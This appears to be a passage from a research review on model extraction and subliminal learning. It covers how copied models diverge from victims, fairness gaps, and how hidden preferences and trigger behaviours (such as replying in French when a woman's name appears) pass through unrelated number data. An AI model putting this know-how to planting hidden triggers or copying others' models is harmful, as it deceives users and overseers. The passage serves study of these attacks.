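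Discrepancy is easier to interpret, but the income result follows partly from the fidelity scores. On a yes-or-no question, two models that each match the victim on 91% of people can disagree with each other on up to 18%. A discrepancy of 8 to 10% means that the variants differ from the victim on partly different people.

The pattern was similar for images and text. Copies of a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays kept a fidelity of about 0.96 at every dropout rate. The Knockoff copy's ambiguity rose from 0.30 to 0.72 as the rate increased, while discrepancy stayed below 0.044. For a BERT model that judged the sentiment of financial news, the Knockoff copy's fidelity stayed above 0.92 while ambiguity rose from 0.14 to 0.87. That test used only 500 variants per rate, so its ambiguity figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

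The design limits how far these numbers apply to real attacks. All the variants come from one extracted copy per attack and dataset, and an attacker would normally use the copy with nothing switched off. Dropout also damages a network in ways that training would usually repair, so some of the disagreements may never occur between separately trained copies. Baltz and colleagues expect the numbers to understate disagreement instead, arguing that dropout explores only the neighbourhood of one copy and that the full range of possible copies is probably wider. Repeating the attacks from scratch would show which effect is larger. The retraining experiment on Fashion-MNIST did repeat the training, and found moderate disagreement on test images.

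Baltz and colleagues also checked whether the variants treated white and Black people differently. One measure is the gap between the two groups' rates of positive predictions. Another, equal opportunity, is the same gap among people whose correct answer is positive. The gaps hardly varied between variants for the question about moving home, but they varied more for income and employment, particularly with the attack that trains on returned probabilities.

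A copy with high fidelity can still treat a small group differently from the victim, because a small group has little weight in the average. Suppose a test set has 900 white and 100 Black loan applicants, and a copy with 97% fidelity disagrees with the victim about 30 of them. If all 30 are Black applicants whom the victim would have approved, the copy's approval rate for Black applicants is 30 points lower than the victim's, while its rate for white applicants is the same.

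### Traits that unrelated data can carry

A copy can also resemble the original in ways unrelated to the queries. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student often answers "owl" when asked for its favourite animal.

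In the original experiments, this worked when teacher and student started from the same base model, but not when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model. A version with small image classifiers helps explain why. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits, but its network also has extra outputs that nobody trains. The student learns only to reproduce those extra outputs on random noise, yet it becomes much better than chance at recognising digits. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that this required the student and teacher to start with identical weights.

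The basic argument is short. Let both networks start at weights $\theta_0$, and let $\Delta$ be the change that training makes to the teacher. Take one extra output for some input, and let $g$ be its gradient, the rate at which it changes with each weight. If $\Delta$ is small, the teacher's output is now higher than the student's by about $g\cdot\Delta$. One training step of size $\eta$ on the squared error then moves the student's weights by a multiple of $\eta\,(g\cdot\Delta)\,g$. To see whether this is towards the teacher, take the product with $\Delta$:

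$$\eta\,(g\cdot\Delta)\,(g\cdot\Delta)=\eta\,(g\cdot\Delta)^2\ge 0.$$

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student against the direction in which the teacher moved, whatever the input. If the networks start from different weights, that causes most of the difference in their outputs, so reducing the difference may have nothing to do with what the teacher learned.

Experiments on larger models mostly fit this explanation. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters, then trained student models on its answers to unrelated questions. A student with the same base model improved from 27.3% to 59.8% on letter counting. A student based on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control, although it reached 80.9% when trained on letter counting directly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*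 (2026) tried to pass on a liking for each of three animals from Qwen to OLMo models and from OLMo to Qwen. In four of the six cases, the student named the animal less often than an untrained model did, and in the other two the increase was at most 1.3 points.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary. They used small models for which they could control the initial weights and the order of the training data, and passed on animal preferences through numbers:

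| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

The rise is the increase in the probability that the student names the animal. Some transfer occurred in every row, but it was usually slight between different models, and the strongest transfer often followed long training that also damaged the student's language ability. The advantage of a shared model disappeared when students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities. These include the probabilities of animal names, so they reveal the preference more directly. When Tang and colleagues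 removed the animal names from training, almost none of the preference transferred between two models of different sizes.

The strength of the effect also depends on how the student is trained. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains a small add-on. Feng and colleagues corrected this conclusion. On 25,800 number lists, a student with the smallest possible add-on named cats as its favourite 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully trained student. With far more data, full training also passed on the preference.

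In model extraction, it therefore matters which model the attacker started from. If the victim is a fine-tuned version of a public model and the attacker starts from the same public model, the copy may pick up traits that nobody could find by reading the transfer set. If the attacker starts from a different model, as a company copying a competitor usually must, the copy will learn mainly what the victim's answers show and will tend to differ from the victim in any behaviour the queries didn't bring out.

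This seems to conflict with Stanton and colleagues' finding that sharing initial weights made no difference. The results probably differ because of how far the teachers' weights moved during training. Stanton and colleagues' teachers started from random weights and ended far from them, whereas fine-tuning changes a finished language model only a little. A student with the same base model therefore starts close to the teacher's final weights, and Stanton and colleagues' students also succeeded when they started that close.

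### Predicting where a copy will disagree

The victim's answers constrain the copy less on inputs further from the ones the attacker sent. On Fashion-MNIST, agreement fell from 93.4% on test images to 60.2% on random inputs. Changing only the context has a similar effect. Nief and colleagues passed a preference for wolves to a student model through number lists that came with an instruction saying the model was ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about animals with that instruction, 13.0% with no instruction, and 0.9% with an instruction saying it was Qwen. Distance from the queries matters here, rather than how realistic an input is. The copied BigML spam filter, for example, matched the original better on random inputs than on real emails.

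A copy is also more likely to disagree with the original on inputs close to the decision boundary. Jagielski and colleagues compared several ways of ranking test images by how typical they are. The distance to the nearest adversarial example, which is how much an image must change before the model labels it differently, was one of the two that best predicted agreement. An attacker can estimate this distance on the copy without querying the original again.

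Rare triggers cause large disagreements that are hard to find. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained students with the same base model on lists of numbers the teacher had generated. The teacher used French on 95.5% of such prompts and the students on 23.5%. None of them used it on other prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 contained a woman's name, the teacher and an average student would still reply in the same language about 99.9% of the time. The students also learned from the teacher's probabilities, an advantage most attackers lack. A student that saw only the numbers needed 50 times as much data and never got above 17.0%. A copy will probably miss a hidden region like the box that Jagielski and colleagues constructed, but we can't predict where such a region is.

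Different starting weights predict differences mainly in behaviour that the queries didn't test. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, a hidden preference typically rose by 35.3 points with the same model and by 0.8 points with different initial weights and data order. In Stanton and colleagues' test on ordinary test images, sharing initial weights made almost no difference, with results of 77.1% and 77.2%.

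An attacker can find some of these weak spots by training several copies on the same transfer set and looking for inputs on which they disagree. The rate of disagreement also limits how high the copies' average fidelity can be, and measuring it takes no new queries. If two copies disagree on 6.6% of images, at least one of them fails to match the victim on each of those images, so their average fidelity can't be higher than 96.7%. The method works for unfamiliar inputs and for those near the decision boundary, but it is much less useful for rare triggers, because copies that have all missed the same trigger will agree with one another.
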